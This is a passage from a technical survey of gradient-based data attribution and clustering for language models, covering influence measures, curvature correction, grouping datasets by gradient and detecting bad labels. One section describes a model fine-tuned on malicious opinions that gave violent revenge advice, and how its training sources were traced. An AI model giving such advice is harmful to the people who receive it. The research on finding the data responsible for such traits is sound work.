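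2. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. They kept the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
4. They ranked about five million training sentences by gradient similarity to each of these test sentences, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

A grammatical test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passes by giving the correct sentence a higher probability. The ranking scores each training sentence by its similarity to the correct sentence minus its similarity to the incorrect one, so that whatever the two test sentences have in common mostly cancels out.

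They trained models in the style of GPT-2 on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows how removing each property affected accuracy at the largest size, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Correct / incorrect example | Trained on all data | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
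| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |

**Negative polarity items** are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question. **Wh-islands** are phrases that a question word can't move out of, so "which" has to stay next to "girls".

The next table gives the average share of the top ten sentences that had the property. All three measures divide out gradient length:

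| Property | Raw gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested facts, such as which city is a country's capital. The best share was 35% for a model trained on a general collection of texts and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. The researchers conclude that K-FAC is the most consistent measure and raw similarity the weakest, although raw similarity did far better than TrackStar on wh-islands.

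Some of these numbers are uncertain. Only 33 test sentences with negative polarity items met the conditions in step 3, and each model was trained only once. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked their wh-island filter by hand, only 62% of the sentences it selected had the property, and it missed 38% of those that did.

The low score for facts is partly due to how hits were counted. A sentence was counted as a hit only if it named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. But in step 2 Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that named only one part, unless the name was very common. They did this because earlier work had found that removing only the sentences with both names doesn't fully suppress a fact. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be sentences that helped the model learn the fact.

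BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, far above any gradient measure, but the test almost guaranteed this. The two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so after the subtraction BM25 searches for "himself", and any sentence containing "himself" has the property by definition. BM25 matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse than the best gradient measure on everything else.

The subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" both contain "Paris", so the name cancels out and BM25 matches only on "France". BM25 did much better when the ranking used only the correct sentence, which fits its success in the earlier comparisons.

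Gradient measures, by contrast, needed the subtraction for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items. Without it, far fewer of K-FAC's top sentences had the property. Most of the nearest neighbours of "The boy hurt himself" are close to it for reasons other than the reflexive pronoun.

### What the misses have in common

Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at the top K-FAC sentences that lacked the property. For grammatical properties, most of these sentences contained part of the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", a partial match could be a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", where "his" also refers back to the subject. For negative polarity items, it could be a sentence with a negation but no polarity item, or one with a polarity item but no negation.

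This suggests the model learns a construction partly from its pieces. But Sindlinger and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen sentences contain the same pieces, and words like "his" and "not" are common.

The hits were narrower than the grammatical categories suggest. In the largest model, 96% of the hits for reflexive pronouns contained the same pronoun as the test sentence. The subtraction encourages this because it penalises sentences that contain the incorrect pronoun. It doesn't have that effect for negative polarity items because both test sentences usually contain the same item, yet 79% of those hits still repeated it. Only 17% contained a different one, such as "ever" for "anymore".

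For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model named only one of the fact's two parts, and 19% named both. Others expressed the right relation with the wrong names or no names.

About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by gradient length. Suppose that every token contributes a gradient of length 1, at right angles to all the others. A text of n tokens then has a gradient of length √n. If one token matches the query exactly and the others are unrelated to it, the inner product is 1 and the cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for a text of four tokens and 0.1 for a text of 100. Dividing by gradient length therefore favours very short texts that mention the right name.

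### Removing the neighbours and retraining

If the measure picks out a sentence that lacks the property, the measure may be wrong, or the model may have learned from that sentence. Retraining the model without such sentences tests which is true. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* for 15 grammatical patterns, using a model with 67 million weights and 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.

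For each pattern, they used handwritten rules to exclude the sentences that contained it directly. They ranked the remaining sentences by RelatIF's curvature-corrected measure, computed with EK-FAC, and removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the data. Then they retrained the model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. For comparison, they removed either 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. They tested the models on sentence pairs not used in the ranking.

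The table shows four of the patterns, averaged over five sets of starting weights:

| Test pair | Original accuracy | Random removed | BM25 removed | EK-FAC removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 77.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 61.7% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
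| Actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |

Removing the EK-FAC sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns and all five sets of starting weights, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on the other patterns by only 0.3. This is the clearest evidence that gradient neighbours without the obvious property can affect a model.

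The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did. But in the cases Dai and colleagues could compare, the influential sentences met the structural conditions in the rules at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For the test pairs about actresses, one of these sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but no relative clause. The influential sentences for related patterns overlapped by 11.7% on average, compared with 5.8% for patterns in different grammatical categories.

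However, some of this evidence was less indirect than it sounds. For agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, the rules matched only nouns on a fixed list. A sentence containing "those products" counted as indirect evidence because "products" wasn't on the list. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how often this happened.

It is also unclear what the models lost. A model that has forgotten a pattern should score about 50% when choosing between two sentences, but several consistently preferred the wrong sentence and scored well below that, one of them 3.7%. Dai and colleagues suggest that, for patterns the original model had barely learned, the removal may have shifted a preference tied to the particular test sentences.

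The experiment supports the ranking for large groups of sentences but doesn't show whether any single neighbour is ranked correctly. Ruis and colleagues ran a similar check on a 7-billion-weight model that they fine-tuned for reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random documents. But deleting influential examples had only weak effects in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so neighbours that matter in one setting may matter little in another.

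### Asking about a concept instead of a whole text

A neighbour can also look wrong because the loss on an answer covers everything in it, including style and incidental details. A training text can therefore be close to the answer for reasons that don't interest the researcher.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the answer with a measure of how strongly a concept, such as malice, is present. This measure is the inner product v · a, where v is a direction in a layer's activations that represents the concept and a is the layer's activations on the answer. They take the gradient of this number and compare it with the loss gradients of the training examples, using EK-FAC as before. The result measures how close a training example is to a concept rather than to another data point.

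In one example, a model fine-tuned on malicious opinions gave violent advice about revenge. Its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The most influential groups of training examples were about legal terms, tax relief and food when influence was measured with the ordinary loss, and about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when it was measured with the malice direction. The legal texts may well have helped the model predict the legal words in its answer, so ranking them highly wasn't necessarily an error.

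Kowal and colleagues tested the two rankings by retraining the model without each ranking's top examples. They used four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. On all four, removing the top examples by concept reduced the model's malice more than removing the top examples by loss, so the concept ranking was better at finding the examples responsible for this trait.

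The advantage was less clear on a collection of real conversations with a small share of toxic material. The best method there was a simpler one that takes the inner product of v with the activations on each training example, without using gradients. Keeping only the 5% of the data ranked safest by this method preserved the model's ability to follow instructions and reduced its harm score from about 2.3 to 0.8.

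This is the fast method that Grünefeld and colleagues cite in their case against curvature correction. But it drops the gradients as well as the curvature matrix, so it doesn't show what the correction contributes. It also sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were faulty solutions to math problems, while the gradient methods still worked.

### Why the curvature correction helps here

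Raw gradient cosine did better than the corrected measures in Hanawa and colleagues' tests on classifiers, but K-FAC did better than raw cosine in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on language models, by 9 to 18 percentage points on every grammatical property. Both measures divided out gradient length, so length can't explain the gap. Ruis and colleagues also found that removing documents by EK-FAC rank lowered accuracy more than removing them by gradient similarity, which is independent evidence for the correction because it comes from retraining.

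Part of the difference comes from the classifier tests. Raw cosine scored almost perfectly on the main test because of the labels, and problems in computing the corrections probably lowered some of their scores.

These points explain why the correction looked poor on classifiers, but not why it helps with text. One possible reason is that the frequent words and punctuation found in every English sentence push the gradients of unrelated sentences in the same direction. The correction would reduce the weight of these shared directions, as it did with the large entry that A and B shared in the three-point example, so that a rarer feature such as a reflexive pronoun counts for more. This is conjecture, because nobody has removed only the shared directions from the gradients to see whether raw cosine then does as well as K-FAC.

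TrackStar's results on wh-islands show that a correction can also do harm. TrackStar downweights features that many of the test queries share, and the wh-island queries all have the same question form, so it may have suppressed the feature it was meant to find. But the queries for the other properties also resembled one another, and TrackStar did better than raw cosine on those properties.

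## Grouping a dataset by gradient

Once we can compare any two data points, we can sort a whole dataset into groups of similar points. Grouping doesn't require a query, so it can turn up patterns that nobody thought to look for. But the groups depend heavily on how we prepare the gradients, as an example with just four data points shows.

Raw gradient cosine separates the four houses perfectly into those whose prices the model overestimates (50 and 100 m²) and those whose prices it underestimates (52 and 96 m²). With the curvature correction, no two houses are similar, since the highest cosine between any two is 0.07. The houses of 50 and 52 m² are nearly opposite, with a cosine of almost −1, and so are those of 96 and 100 m². A method that ignores the sign of the cosine would therefore pair the two small houses and the two large ones.

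### From gradients to groups

Most grouping methods use some or all of these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example.
2. Whiten the gradients to correct for curvature. Without this step, a few steep directions dominate, and points can look alike because of one large entry they share, as A and B did in the three-point example.
3. Scale every gradient to length 1. Otherwise the examples that the model fits worst have too much effect. **K-means**, a common clustering method, places K centres so that the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. A gradient 99 times as long as the rest can add almost 10,000 times as much to that total, so one mislabelled example may get a group to itself. Scaling also has a cost, because it gives full weight to tiny gradients whose direction may be mostly noise.
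4. Reduce the number of entries. Five thousand gradients with 2.2 million entries each take up 44 gigabytes, which is too much for most clustering software. Random projection adds some noise to every cosine, while keeping only the steepest directions discards any pattern that lies in the flat ones.
5. Cluster or factorise. Clustering usually puts each example in exactly one group. Factorising writes each gradient as a sum of a few shared directions, so a request for a bulleted list of Python functions can count as both a list and code.

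### Tokens that need the same skill

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that language models learn many separate skills and uses gradients to look for them. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a Pythia model with 19 million weights, not counting embeddings, predicted correctly with a probability above 0.9. They left out many of the tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. They also left out the gradients of the input and output embeddings, which may reflect the words more than the computation.

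The researchers compared the tokens by gradient cosine, with no curvature correction, and sorted them into 400 groups using spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a network and cuts it where the links are weak. Many of the groups, though not all, made sense. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were various numbers. Most groups, however, consisted of predictions of the same token. After reading them, the researchers judged that the members usually shared a reason for the prediction as well.

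We would expect the shared tokens. Even without the output embeddings, the residual on the correct token shapes the error signals in every layer, whatever the reason for the prediction.

The researchers also tried the method on a network that had learned 500 small puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether a particular set of three input bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and a separate bit indicates which puzzle to solve. Inputs from the same puzzle had more similar gradients on average. This was an easy test because the separate bit has its own weights in the first layer, but the method still got the group sizes wrong. The true puzzle frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of −1.4, while the group sizes gave an exponent of about −1.1.

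Language data is harder to group, because predicting a token may require several skills at once. The researchers found that the loss on most tokens dropped at several model sizes rather than once, which suggests that several skills contribute. They call the assumption of one skill per token "likely unrealistic".

### Components of a fine-tuning dataset

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) avoids that assumption by factorising the gradients. They came from Gemma-3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses. The fine-tuning used **LoRA**, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Here it added 136 matrices with 2.2 million weights in total, all in the attention layers. The gradients cover only these added weights, so they don't show what an example would change in the rest of the model.

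Rosser's method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each of the 5,000 examples.
2. For each of the 136 matrices, keep the 50 directions in which EK-FAC finds the most curvature, and divide each entry by the square root of its curvature. This leaves 6,800 numbers per example.
3. Scale each result to length 1.
4. Find 500 directions, which Rosser calls atoms, such that a sum of a few of them approximates each example. A penalty on the coefficients keeps most of them at zero.
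5. Score each component's coherence, which is the average cosine between the raw gradients of the 20 examples that use it most.

All this took about 25 minutes. Only 5 of the 500 components had a coherence above 0.5, and only 43 were above 0.1. Rosser considers most of the others noise or overly broad mixtures. The table shows the five most coherent components and four others, with Rosser's descriptions based on the top 20 examples:

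| Component | Coherence | Examples that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 0.725 | 139 |
| Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| Yes/no and true/false answers | 0.647 | 156 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| Sorting items into categories | 0.614 | 176 |
| Writing code | 0.201 | 25 |
| Explanations of several sentences | 0.165 | 161 |
| Essays and other long texts | 0.154 | 45 |
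| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 143 |

The clearest components correspond to tasks rather than topics such as science or history. Rosser concludes that the gradients are organised by how the model responds, which fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that models learn procedures from many documents. But the 5,000 examples came from a collection built around tasks, and Rosser notes that more natural text might give different components.

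The coherence scores are also biased towards short answers, as the cosine was in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on facts. By the same simplified calculation, two matching one-token answers have a cosine of 1, while two 100-token answers that share ten tokens have a cosine of 0.1. A group of essays could therefore hardly score as high as a group of yes/no answers, even if the model handled all the essays the same way.

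A real component can also score low because some examples may use it with a negative coefficient. Rosser counts any example whose coefficient isn't zero, so the top 20 may include examples whose gradients point in opposite directions, which lowers the average cosine. The two small houses would share a component in this way after whitening, but their raw cosine is below −0.999. Rosser also doesn't report the coherence of 20 examples chosen at random, so it's hard to say how low a score has to be before it's no better than chance.

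### Adding a component to the weights

Rosser then tested whether the components could change the model's behaviour. This involved converting five of them back into changes to the LoRA weights and adding each one to the model, in both directions and at five strengths. For each component there were 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. A simple text search counted how often it appeared:

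| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes or no | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Coherence didn't predict the size of the effect. The component for bulleted lists had low coherence but raised their use by 61 percentage points, while the one for yes/no answers had the highest coherence of the five and raised their use by only 12. Rosser suggests that the effect also depends on how much the model already favours the behaviour. Five components are too few to rule out a weaker relationship.

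The increase in bulleted lists is better evidence than the decreases. A large enough change to the weights can remove almost any behaviour by damaging the model, and Rosser reports that the strongest changes for yes/no answers made the model incoherent. Random damage is unlikely to produce tidy lists. But the model seems to have used bullets by default, rather than only when a question called for them. With bullets in 94% of its answers, it must have used them for at least about 34 of the roughly 40 questions that didn't call for them.

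### Domains and teachers

*GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) grouped examples and trained a separate set of LoRA weights, called an expert, on each group, so that examples with conflicting gradients wouldn't have to share weights. It measured similarity by the cosine between raw LoRA gradients, without curvature correction, after a short warm-up on 5% of the data. One dataset had 12,000 examples, divided equally among finance, stories, code and mathematics.

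The groups didn't follow these four labels exactly. The most distinctive words in one group included "function", "return" and "price", which suggests a mixture of code and finance. Another combined "prime" and "matrix" with "loop". But several groups matched a single domain quite well, including one with "stock", "tax" and "loan" and another with "mom", "happy" and "once". Word lists can't show that the model treats the finance and code examples in a mixed group alike, since both may just contain calculations.

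In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) had a known answer to check against. Their dataset contained solutions to mathematical problems by two other language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed gradients with a third model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, then compressed them by random projection and clustered them, again without a curvature correction. The clusters recovered which model had written each solution with an F1 score of 98.7%. (F1 combines the share of a group that belongs there with the share of the true members that it captures.)

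This result shows that the gradients divided mainly by the author's style, not by the type of problem. But the two models may also be easy to tell apart by their wording alone, and Wu and colleagues don't report how well a text-based method would do.

They then clustered a dataset with no known division and trained the model to produce solutions of each type on demand. Given many attempts per problem, it solved more problems than a model trained in the ordinary way. This is weak evidence that the clusters were meaningful, because dividing the data at random had also sometimes helped in an earlier experiment on number puzzles, and they don't report a random division for this dataset.

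### Who corrects for curvature

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) applied the correction in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, the first work to use influence functions for clustering. They wanted to sort a classifier's mistakes into groups that were "wrong for the same reason". They approximated the inverse Hessian using 100 directions, whitened the gradients of the test examples and clustered them with K-means.

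They also gave a reason to cluster whitened gradients rather than raw ones. Let u and v be the whitened gradients of two test examples, and t that of a training example. The training example's influence on the two differs by t · (u − v), which is at most ‖t‖ ‖u − v‖ in absolute value. If u and v are close, every training example therefore has nearly the same estimated effect on both test examples, which closeness between raw gradients does not guarantee.

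Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters*, applied a diagonal correction, dividing each gradient entry by the square root of the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps. They took the gradient of the instruction without the response so that they could compute the same gradient for a new request.

*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with an average of the last hidden activations, weighting each token by one minus the probability that the model gave it. This needs no backward pass. But the residual in a real last-layer gradient has an entry for every possible token, and this average keeps only the size of the error on the correct one. Two examples with the same activations and contradictory answers would look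 identical, although their true gradients may conflict.

| Source | Curvature correction | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* | None | 400, among other values |
| Wang, Adebayo and colleagues | Low-rank inverse Hessian | Chosen by the user, or by a rule about accuracy and size |
| Li and colleagues | Diagonal, from Adam | 8 to 10, after splitting large groups |
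| Sridharan and colleagues | None | Chosen by how well the groups separate |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Not reported |
| Rosser | EK-FAC | 500 components |
| Kim and colleagues | None | One per processor |

None of the main experiments in these papers compares the same grouping with and without the correction. Rosser argues that without it, steep directions would obscure meaningful structure. This is plausible, since K-FAC did better than raw cosine at finding sentences with a given grammatical property. But the coherence score uses raw gradients, so by the same argument steep directions may dominate it. The 98.7% result from Wu and colleagues also shows that a pronounced difference can be detected without any correction.

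### Would text embeddings find the same groups?

Computing gradients is worthwhile only if they reveal groups that the text alone doesn't. Sridharan and colleagues compared the two kinds of similarity on 500 pairs of sentences and found little correlation between them. They also trained experts on groups from each method. On the four-domain dataset, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the average accuracy was:

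| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One set of LoRA weights for all the data | 48.1% |
| Experts on random groups | 38.3% |
| Experts on groups of text embeddings | 53.3% |
| Experts on groups of gradients | 59.1% |

In the same paper, however, an example's text almost always showed which gradient group it belonged to. The system has to choose an expert to answer each new question, and a small text classifier chose correctly 99.4% of the time. Comparing the question's text embedding with the average embedding of each group gave the correct choice 95.1% of the time. That leaves few examples to explain the gap of nearly six points. The number of groups may explain some of it, since the embedding method always used five, while the word lists for the gradient method describe seven.

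The two findings are compatible. Two sentences from one domain can have similar meanings but unrelated gradients, even though finance questions as a whole differ from stories in both text and gradient. Text embeddings should therefore be better at separating broad groups than at finding the nearest neighbours of one example.

Gradients have a clearer advantage for classifier errors. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues compared their gradient-based method with Domino on a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted faults, such as a class with too few training examples. Domino clusters embeddings from a separate image-and-text model along with the classifier's labels and predictions. The gradient-based method identified the faulty examples more precisely in eight of the nine combinations of fault and data type. For rare classes in ordinary photographs, 65% of its top ten examples were correct, compared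 with 40% for Domino. Domino did better only on mislabelled medical recordings, where it scored 90% and the gradient-based method scored 81%.

Part of this advantage may come from using the classifier under study instead of a separate model, which can also be done with activations. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) reports that patterns in the model's own activations helped in selecting reasoning examples for training, without any use of gradients, while groups of text embeddings did not help.

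### The number of groups and the moment of measurement

A dataset rarely has one correct number of groups. Sridharan and colleagues tried several on a set of mathematics problems, and both accuracy and the separation between groups peaked at five. Rosser's 500 components include three for correcting grammar and five for writing code. With fewer components, those for the same task might have merged. The penalty on the coefficients also affects the grouping. At a tenth of Rosser's setting, a typical component involved about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples, and at ten times Rosser's setting every coefficient was zero. Kim and colleagues set the number of groups equal to the number of processors, so using more processors would divide the same data differently.

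Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by how their losses vary with parts of the model, without choosing the number of groups in advance. They first removed the variation common to all tokens, which would otherwise have dominated the distances. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets with many links inside and few leading out, which gave 510 groups. They still had to set the number of neighbours and how isolated a group had to be.

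Li and colleagues found that different random seeds gave identical or similar clusters. This suggests that the clustering algorithm is stable, but the gradients came from the same training run each time. A retrained model might well produce different groups, given how much K and Søgaard's neighbours changed between runs.

The groups also depend on when in training one computes the gradients. Early gradients mostly reflect what the model has yet to learn, while late ones reflect the errors that remain. Lee and colleagues showed that the influence between two examples can change sign during training, so a pair that belongs together at one checkpoint may conflict at the next. Li and colleagues average each example's gradients over several checkpoints. This makes the result less dependent on any one checkpoint but can hide these changes.

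*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) instead uses the whole course of training. The researchers trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and split the changes in each token's loss along several directions taken from the Hessian. Clustering the resulting parts revealed when the model learned to carry a digit. Clustering the ordinary loss curves didn't, since at most 51% of the tokens in any of those clusters involved carrying. A skill can therefore be invisible in the total loss but show up along particular Hessian directions.

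### Groups and mechanisms

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* treats gradient similarity as a "proxy for *mechanistic similarity*", meaning that the model uses the same internal parts for both predictions. The network that compared two thermometers gives this some support, since readings that switched on different neurons had almost unrelated gradients. But the house model has only one mechanism, a multiplication and an addition, and its raw gradients still form two perfect groups. Data points can also group together because they share errors, labels or answer formats.

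Some groups are hard to explain by labels. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues found one on ImageNet that combined misclassified photographs of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The four training images that most harmed the group all showed a clock hand, which is shaped roughly like a thin snake. This suggests a common cause for both kinds of error, but they inferred it from looking at the pictures and didn't test it by changing the model or the images.

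Adding a component to the weights is a more direct test, but part of its success is expected because, by the definition of a gradient, a small step along a direction that a group's gradients share lowers the loss on that group. Rosser's result goes beyond this, since the questions were new and the changes were large. But ordinary training on a few bulleted answers might have had the same effect, and Rosser didn't compare the two methods.

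A stronger test would show that the change affects only the group, in a model whose mechanisms are already known. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) did this with very small networks in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They factorised gradients of the difference between the model's outputs on two random inputs, without using labels or correcting for curvature. One network squared each of five numbers. The method found one component for each number, and moving the weights along a component mainly changed the matching output, even for fairly large steps.

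These networks were favourable cases because only a few of their inputs were active at a time. When Chrisman and colleagues applied the method to one layer of a language model with 8 million weights, 100 components left 40% of the gradients unexplained. Many of the components looked meaningful, such as one for predicting "you" after "Thank", but the researchers didn't test what happens when the weights move along them.

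Gordon and colleagues trace their groups to patterns in the training data. Two tokens fall in the same group if they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned to respond to those reasons. They can also do so because the model hasn't learned the difference between them. The groups that Gordon and colleagues found in a model with 14 million weights remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion, which probably don't all make these predictions in the same way. Such a group may therefore reflect regularities in the text more than the mechanisms of any one model.

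## Finding bad labels, choosing examples and counting neighbours

A measure of closeness can be useful for finding wrong labels or choosing training examples even if it doesn't help explain how a model works. Both uses are fairly easy to test. An experimenter can plant wrong labels in a dataset and check whether the measure ranks them near the top of a list, or train a model on the chosen examples and check whether it performs better.

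### Labels that don't fit

The simplest way to look for wrong labels is to rank the training examples by self-influence. But unusual examples with correct labels also rank high, and mislabelled examples have almost no self-influence once the network has memorised them.

The alternative is to compare each example's label with its neighbours' labels. Two photographs can be close in pixels and show different things, so disagreement between pixel neighbours is weak evidence of a bad label. A label that differs from the rest is more suspicious when the model treats the whole group of examples alike. This comparison takes more than two examples. The prices of the 50 and 52 m² houses pull the model in opposite directions, but the pair alone doesn't show which price is odd.

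Khanna and colleagues tested the Fisher kernel on 4,137 training emails labelled as spam or legitimate. They set aside 500 with correct labels and flipped the labels of 20% of the rest, about 730 emails. After training a classifier on the noisy data, they used the kernel to pick the training emails most responsible for its mistakes on the 500 clean emails. A simulated reviewer then checked the picks in order and corrected any wrong labels. This fixed more labels and gave higher test accuracy than checking emails in order of self-influence or at random, however many the reviewer checked.

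Some of the Fisher kernel's lead over self-influence may come from extra information. Every method trained on the 500 clean emails, but only the Fisher kernel used the model's mistakes on them to decide what to check.

Khanna and colleagues' other experiment used real images of handwritten digits, with no planted errors. A small convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 98.9% of the 4s and 9s, which means about 22 mistakes in roughly 2,000 images. They picked the 300 training images most responsible for these mistakes, removed some of them and retrained. Accuracy rose as they removed up to 200 images and fell when they removed all 300, probably because that also removed useful images. Removing random images generally lowered accuracy. They also chose, by eye, the 50 most badly formed digits among the 300, and removing those helped about as much as removing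 the algorithm's top 100.

However, they chose the images using mistakes on the test set and then measured the improvement on the same test set. The result suggests that the images contributed to those mistakes, but not that the cleaned network would classify new digits more accurately. The improvement is also only a handful of digits, because the network made so few mistakes to begin with.

### Activations instead of gradients

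Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, compared gradients with a measure that needs less computation. For each training example, their method uses the activations of the last hidden layer to find the most similar examples in a trusted set of 1,000. It then calculates the share of these neighbours with the same label as the example. The lower the share, the more suspect the label. The method can also replace the label if at least about 80% of the neighbours share a different one.

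They fine-tuned BERT on web search snippets in eight classes and on film reviews in two, after planting three kinds of wrong label. Random noise changes labels to any other class, and systematic noise always changes a given class to the same wrong one. Clustered noise changes the labels of examples that lie close together, as someone sabotaging the data might. The table shows test accuracy (%) after they removed the most suspect 20% of the data and retrained:

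| Ranked by | Snippets, random | Snippets, systematic | Snippets, clustered | Reviews, random | Reviews, systematic | Reviews, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 88.6 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 86.0 |
| Model's probability for the label | 86.1 | 87.4 | 78.0 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 86.7 |
| Influence function | 83.2 | 81.7 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 87.1 |
| Raw gradient inner product | 86.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 82.9 |
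| Raw gradient cosine | 73.8 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 86.8 |
| Activation cosine | 89.4 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 87.8 |

Of the nine rankings tested, only the activation cosine improved accuracy in every column, although it was the best in only two. Many of the differences on the reviews are too small to matter. The reviews have only two classes, so each example has one possible wrong label, and random and systematic noise are the same. Accuracy with nothing removed still differs by 0.6 points between the random and systematic columns, so a gap of that size can arise by chance.

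Eight of the nine rankings made the model worse on snippets with random noise. Dang and colleagues suggest that a little random noise helps a network generalise, but losing good examples along with the bad ones could also explain the drop.

The method depends on a model that has learned the task. On snippets with 20% random noise, its detection accuracy was 93% with activations from the BERT fine-tuned on the noisy labels, and 71% with activations from Llama 3.1, a much larger general language model that hadn't been trained on the task. On the reviews, the figures were 79% and 42%.

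Dang and colleagues justify their method with a calculation about last-layer gradients, which I find harder to accept than the results.

The calculation shows that the inner product of two examples is much larger in magnitude when they have the same label than when they have different labels, and that the ratio grows with the number of classes. But the calculation uses the dataset's labels, so a mislabelled example comes out closest to the class it was wrongly assigned. Comparing activations avoids this problem, because an example's own label affects its activations only through training.

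### Choosing a small set without repeats

To choose examples, Khanna and colleagues look for a small set of training points whose gradients, suitably weighted, add up to the average gradient of a validation set. The score of a set is

zᵀK⁻¹z

where z lists each chosen point's average similarity to the validation points, and K holds the similarities among the chosen points. A greedy algorithm starts with nothing and keeps adding whichever point raises the score most.

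Suppose every point has a similarity of 1 to itself. Points A and B are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.99 to each other and 0.8 to the validation set. Point C has a similarity of 0.5 to the validation set and 0 to A. The score of A alone is 0.8² = 0.64. Adding B raises it to 0.643, while adding C raises it to 0.89. The algorithm therefore picks C, although B is more similar to the validation set.

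The score stays the same if a point's gradient reverses direction, so the algorithm can also choose points that would harm the model on the validation data. That is useful for finding bad labels but not for choosing what to train on.

Khanna and colleagues tried the algorithm on a dataset of chemicals labelled by whether they are reactive, and on a dataset of places labelled by whether a type of tree grows there. Across the subset sizes they tried, logistic regressions trained on the chosen points predicted the test data better than those trained on random subsets or on **coresets**, which are small samples built to imitate the likelihood of the full training set.

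But coresets are meant to save computation, and the algorithm doesn't save any training because it needs a model already trained on all the data. For 20,000 training points, it needs a table of 400 million similarities. It also used a validation set as its target, which the coreset method doesn't. The results support it as a way to summarise a dataset for a given model.

### Choosing fine-tuning data for a task

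A language model's developers may have hundreds of thousands of instructions with answers, and want the ones that will help with a particular task. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, choose them using only a few examples of the task:

1. Fine-tune a set of LoRA weights on a random 5% of the candidates, and save the model after each of four passes.
2. At each of these checkpoints, compute every candidate's gradient and convert it into the step that the Adam optimiser would take.
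3. Compress these steps, and the gradients of the task examples, to 8,192 numbers each by random projection.
4. Take the cosine between each candidate's step and the average gradient of each part of the task, and add up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.
5. Keep the 5% of candidates with the highest score on any part of the task.

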